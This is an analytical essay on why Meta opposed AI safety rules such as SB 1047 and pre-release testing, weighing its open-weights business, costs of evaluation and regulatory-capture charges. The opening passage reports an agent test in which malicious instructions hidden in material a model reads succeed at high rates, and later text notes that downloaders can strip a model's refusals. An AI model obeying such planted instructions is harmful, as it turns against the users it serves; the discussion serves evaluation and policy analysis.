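Testing can also protect honest users. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares how AI models behave as agents. One of its tests hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. Within 15 tries, attackers succeeded in 94.3% of cases against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and in 2.3% against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A business that reads those figures can choose another model or add its own protection. An evaluator should therefore test an open model as released as well as in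 its worst case, since most users will never modify it.

But scrutiny after release works less well for models than for ordinary open-source software. If someone finds a flaw in a web browser, the developers repair it and honest users install the update. Repairing a published model that can help to make a weapon doesn't help, because people who want to make one will keep the old version. Researchers can still use the discovery to improve the next model and warn defenders, but the developer can fix or withhold the current model only if the problem is found before release.

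A developer can get some of the benefit of public scrutiny before release by giving the weights to selected outsiders. Meta gave Artificial Analysis early access to Muse Glimmer, though for general benchmarks and not for tests of dangerous abilities. The value of scrutiny is therefore a good reason to publish safe models and to let more people examine risky ones before release, but it doesn't justify skipping that examination.

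### The modification nobody thought of

No evaluator can try everything that outsiders might do to a model over several years, because they may have better training methods, better tools or data that the developer lacked. A good result therefore shows only that a skilled team failed to make the model dangerous with the methods available at the time.

This is a strong objection to any rule that makes a developer guarantee the behaviour of every derivative model, which was part of the dispute over liability in SB 1047, but a weak objection to testing. OpenAI said that a rigorous assessment should cover a "reasonable range" of feasible modifications, a standard that a careful company can meet. The evaluator can allow for other modifications by setting the limit for passing some way below the dangerous level. The size of that margin is partly guesswork, and a cautious regulator could easily make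 it so large that useful models were never released.

Cost is a better argument against some testing requirements. Meta can spend $1 million attacking its own model, but a university department that wants to publish a small one can't, so requiring this of both would mainly stop the university. Compute thresholds avoid most of this problem because small developers rarely reach them.

A test is also a waste of money if no plausible result would change the decision. For a model like Glimmer, which is no better in general than several models already available, a full worst-case exercise would probably be excessive. A short check for unusual strength in biology or hacking would be enough, because a model with a middling general score can still be very good at one of them. Muse Spark Open is a stronger candidate for the full exercise, since Meta had rated the original Muse Spark as high-risk without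 its safeguards.

Meta already accepts that it may be right to keep a model's weights private. Kitson reports that the company kept its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed, and that Alexandr Wang, speaking for Meta, gave security as one of the reasons. Meta could act on that concern only because it considered security while the weights were still private.

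## Does the open-weights business explain Meta's opposition?

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, cited performance as well as security as reasons for generally keeping the company's most advanced models closed, Kitson reports. Zuckerberg had earlier argued for publishing leading models, saying it was good for both the world and Meta. He made that case in an open letter, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", in July 2024, a month after Meta attacked SB 1047. A company that gains from publishing weights has a reason to fight rules that make publishing harder. This motive explains some of Meta's objections in 2024, but much less of what it did after it began to close its models.

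### What Meta gets from a free model

Advertising brought in nearly 98% of Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or $63.06 billion of $64.60 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). A company that sells access to a model loses customers if it also gives the model away, but Meta had no such customers in 2024. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, quotes Zuckerberg: "Releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research."

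A free model can still help Meta financially, because outside developers improve the tools it uses. A model needs other software to run quickly and cheaply. If thousands of companies build on Llama, their engineers will write that software with Llama in mind, and Meta can use the results in its own products. Zuckerberg said that Meta's models would have to be open "generation after generation" to become the industry standard, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*. Meta has also added code to SGLang, a free program for running models, as Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* reports. Meta claims this code makes some individual operations up to 3.95 times as fast, though the overall gain on one AMD chip was only 3%.

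Zuckerberg also wanted to avoid depending on another company's technology. He named Apple's restrictions on what Meta can build for Apple devices as a major reason for supporting open source. In 2020, Apple limited advertisers' ability to track people, which directly threatened Meta's revenue, according to TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto*. If Meta had to rent its AI from OpenAI or Google, it could end up in a similar position.

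Free models also weaken rivals that sell access. When a free model is nearly as good as a closed one, customers can run it themselves or pay a hosting company slightly more than its computing costs. The seller then has to cut its price or offer something clearly better. Chinese open models have already pushed American companies to lower their prices, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026). In 2024, sceptics suspected Meta of wanting this effect, arguing that it had come late to AI and was trying to "blow open the field", according to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024).

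These benefits are hard to quantify. Nolan writes that Llama gave Meta influence over the wider industry while rivals earned more by selling access to their models.

The cost of building models is much clearer. Meta (2026) reported capital expenditure of $34.91 billion for the third quarter, more than the $32.79 billion in cash its operations generated. When Muse Spark launched as a closed model, The Decoder wrote that Meta's AI spending would eventually have to start paying for itself. In July 2026 the company opened Meta Model API, its first paid access to its models, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. On 8 September it launched the Muse agent.

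Muse is mostly free to use. On the October earnings call, Zuckerberg predicted it would eventually earn more per user than Facebook or Instagram, and said Meta might take a small cut of the transactions Muse handles. He also warned that "this will take some time", according to The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result*. A Deutsche Bank analyst put Muse's 2030 revenue at between $2.4 billion and $36 billion.

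Zuckerberg's 2024 argument is weaker now that Meta sells access to its models, because publishing weights as good as the model it sells would undercut that business. Meta can also put pressure on rivals' prices without publishing weights, as it did by pricing the closed Muse Spark 1.1 below comparable models.

### From Llama to Muse

Meta launched the Llama family in February 2023 and published the weights of its leading models for the next two years. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024 alongside Zuckerberg's letter. Llama 4 followed in April 2025 but failed to win over developers, which forced Zuckerberg to change strategy, according to Insider.gr's *Νέο μοντέλο τεχνητής νοημοσύνης από Meta*.

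Llama 4 also damaged trust in Meta's own test results. Fortune (2026) reports that the company later admitted to raising some benchmark scores with unreleased, specialised versions of the model. Those benchmarks tested ability rather than safety, but the episode gives evaluators a good reason to check that the model they test is the one the public will get.

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Wang (*Life After Llama*). At the end of July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. This was only a partial reversal, since he had said in 2024 that a significant change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to publish a model. On a call with investors in October 2025, he still described Meta's approach as "advancing open source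 AI" (Meta, 2025).

Meta departed from its open-weights approach on 8 April 2026, when it released Muse Spark. People could use the model through Meta's website and app, and selected developers got a private preview, but Meta did not offer it for download. The same day, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

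He began to keep that promise on 10 August, when Meta released the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without Llama's restriction on very large companies. Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, "in the next few weeks", as Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) puts it.

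Meta published those weights in a modified form, as Muse Spark Open, on 15 October, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. This was just over nine weeks after the promise. Arab48 reports that the model is based on Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. By then Meta had launched the stronger Muse Wonder, so it was no longer publishing its best model. OpenAI had done much the same in 2025, when it published gpt-oss and kept its stronger models closed.

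### Who would pay for a 30-day review?

Suppose a law made every new frontier model wait 30 days while the government tested it. A company that sells access earns $3 billion a month, and its new model would raise that by 20%. The wait costs it about $600 million in extra sales. (These figures are invented.)

Meta is an advertising company that gives its models away, so it would lose no sales by delaying a release for evaluation. Its advertising brought in about $21 billion a month in the third quarter, and nearly all of that would have come in whether or not it published a new model. If a release were delayed by a month, Meta might lose some developers to other models, along with some of the improvements they would have made.

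A start-up that builds on the published weights can keep using the version it has already downloaded while it waits a month for a better one. The wait matters little if its competitors are waiting too. If a Chinese company publishes a better model in the meantime, the start-up may switch to it, which would be a bigger concern for Meta than for the start-up.

A bad test result would affect the three businesses quite differently.

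| Business | Cost of a 30-day wait | Cost of a bad result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seller of model access | A month of extra sales | Often limited, because it can add filters or choose its customers |
| Advertising company that publishes weights | Few or no sales, but perhaps some developers | Possibly the whole release, because downloaders can remove the safeguards |
| Start-up building on the weights | A month without the improvement | The new model, unless it can pay for access instead |

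The open-weights business therefore gives Meta a good reason to oppose strict pass marks and liability for modified copies. Rob Sherman's letter on SB 1047 fits this explanation well. But the open-weights business gives Meta much less reason to oppose a short delay, which was Zuckerberg's main complaint in August 2026. By then Meta was selling access and preparing to launch the Muse agent, so it would have lost sales and users during a delay, as OpenAI would.

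TechCentral.ie suggests that flexible rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic. That advantage would apply to open models like Glimmer, but not to Muse Wonder while Meta keeps it closed.

### Did closing the models soften Meta's position?

Meta's opposition did not fade as the company stopped publishing its best models, which suggests that open weights were not the main reason for it. Meta refused the EU code less than two weeks before Zuckerberg's July 2025 warning about what to publish, and announced its California super PAC in August. After keeping Muse Spark's weights closed in April 2026, Meta went for months without signing an agreement with CAISI, and Zuckerberg argued against a fixed review period. Meta accepted an outside auditor in the September accord, but so did OpenAI and Anthropic, so its release policy is a poor explanation for that concession.

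In 2024 Meta objected to duties on open-source providers and to being held responsible for harm done with other people's modified copies. In 2026 it cited delay and competition with China instead. Closing its models had removed one commercial reason to oppose binding rules but created another.

The events of 2025 are weaker evidence than they appear. When Meta refused the code, it had recently published Llama 4 and had not yet announced a closed successor. It may also have wanted to keep the option of publishing weights later. In April 2026 Wang said that the company had "plans to open-source future versions" of Muse, and a company that expects to publish again has reason to keep opposing rules against publishing. A clean test would require a period in which Meta had given up open weights permanently, and there hasn't been one.

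### Do other publishers of weights object too?

Mistral publishes weights and signed the whole EU code, so an open developer can evidently accept it. Kitson reports that Mistral has since released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, to compete with Chinese open models, so the code has not stopped it from building very large models. But Mistral's signature does not mean that it found the code cheap to follow or sensible, since it is a French company that needs goodwill in Brussels more than Meta does, and it had asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act.

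Whether a company published its models was a poor guide to its position on SB 1047. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill although they kept their best models closed, while Anthropic, which also sells closed models, gave the amended version cautious support. Open weights could still explain Meta's opposition, because companies can oppose the same bill for different reasons. OpenAI, for example, mainly wanted federal rules instead.

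It was a better guide to which clauses a company disliked. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, for example, shared Meta's concern about modified copies.

Whether a company signed the EU code may depend more on who its customers are than on whether it releases open weights. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Mistral sell AI to businesses, which want to know that their supplier complies with European law. In 2025 Meta's customers were overwhelmingly advertisers, who had little reason to care how it tested Llama. This explanation is an inference, and it does not fully account for xAI's partial signature. If it is right, Meta should become more willing to sign such codes as it sells more model access to businesses.

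### Three other explanations

Three other factors could explain Meta's opposition: a general dislike of regulation, its lag behind the leading developers, and a sincere fear of concentrated power. All of them could apply at once. The table shows how well each explanation, taken alone, fits each observation.

| Observation | Open weights | Dislike of regulation | Behind the leaders | Fear of concentrated power |
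| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta fought SB 1047 while publishing its best models | Fits | Fits | Neutral | Fits |
| OpenAI and Google fought it with closed models | Weakly against | Fits | Weakly against | Neutral |
| Meta refused the code and set up its super PAC while turning towards closed models | Weakly against | Fits | Neutral | Neutral |
| Mistral publishes weights and signed the code | Against | Neutral | Against | Neutral |
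| Zuckerberg opposed a fixed review period in August 2026 | Weakly against | Fits | Neutral | Fits |
| Zuckerberg supports export controls on AI chips | Fits | Against | Neutral | Weakly against |
| Meta keeps Muse Wonder closed | Against | Neutral | Fits | Weakly against |

Dislike of regulation fits most rows, partly because it is so broad. Most companies would prefer fewer rules, so a general dislike of them can't explain why Meta refused the code when Google and OpenAI signed. Zuckerberg also supports some regulation. In the essay that Meta published in August 2026, he backed continued export controls on chips and tighter limits on producing and distributing harmful materials, which would mainly affect others. His support for these rules is still consistent with a narrower explanation, that Meta dislikes rules that bind Meta. Meta could disprove this by supporting a binding test of its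 own models before the rule became law, but there is no clear example of that so far.

Meta's lag behind its competitors explains why it gave models away better than it explains why it opposed testing them. A company with no leading product to sell has less to lose by publishing its models, and Meta kept Muse Wonder closed, calling it "our first frontier model". But Meta also kept Muse Spark closed, even though it trailed the leading models in coding, reasoning and writing, according to a New York Times assessment quoted by TechTarget.

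A company that is behind might welcome some forms of testing. A rule that covers only the most capable models affects the leaders first and gives others time to catch up. If every company has to wait 30 days to release a model, the gap stays the same. Meta might still object because it expected to catch up soon, but Mistral was also behind the leaders and signed the EU's code of practice.

It is harder to judge whether Zuckerberg sincerely believes his case for open models. In 2024 he wrote that open source would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies", and he made much the same argument in 2026, after Meta had begun selling access to closed models. That consistency is some evidence that he believes it. Fear of concentrated power is also a principled reason to oppose requiring official approval for releases, because an agency that can block a model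 has considerable power. But it gives him little reason to oppose independent audits or published test results, which limit the power of AI companies.

He applies the principle less strictly to Meta. In October 2026 the company's board approved a new class of non-voting shares, which Meta can use to raise money, pay staff and buy companies without diluting his control. A committee of independent directors cited keeping him in charge as one reason for the change. People can fear others' power more than their own, so this does not show that he was insincere.

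Meta's licence terms also give little evidence of its motives. Llama's licence required the largest companies to ask for permission, which could serve either to spread power or to hinder rivals. Glimmer's looser terms make it easier for everyone to use, which helps Meta if it wants developers to adopt its technology.

Kitson contrasts the closed Muse Wonder with Zuckerberg's suggestion, on the Sources podcast, that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because Zuckerberg's essay warned against laboratories "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves", and a company that sells access to a model is not doing that. But if wide access through a closed service is enough to spread power, a test that stops only the publication of weights does not threaten his main goal.

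### Accusations of regulatory capture

Critics accuse Meta of using openness as cover for its own interests. Chris Tozzi, writing for TechTarget, says a cynic might see Zuckerberg's essay as an attempt to set Meta apart because it is falling behind. The essay's requests support part of the charge. Zuckerberg wants fewer restrictions on training data and distillation, which would help Meta catch up, and companies can capture regulation by weakening rules as well as by adding them. PPC Land notes that the export controls he supports would constrain competitors without reducing Meta's supply of chips.

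Meta's side, LeCun most bluntly, makes the opposite charge, that sellers of closed models want rules that shut out open competitors. Some evidence supports this. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for government help against large-scale distillation. Such help would make it harder for open developers to catch up cheaply, but it would not require anyone to test a model before release.

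The charge does not explain closed developers' positions on testing well. A closed developer that believed LeCun's warnings about SB 1047 and wanted to shut out open models should have welcomed the bill, but OpenAI and Google opposed it. Anthropic's cautious support is more consistent with the charge, but also with the company's stated concern about dangerous models.

Both charges could be partly true, but they don't settle whether a particular rule is good. A more useful question is whether the rule burdens open models more than their risks justify. A requirement to test a modified copy is reasonable even if it helps Anthropic, because people who download a model can remove its refusals. A ban on publishing any model above a certain size would be much harder to defend, since it would also block harmless models. Exempting all open models from testing would suit Meta, but developers can't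 recall those models after release.
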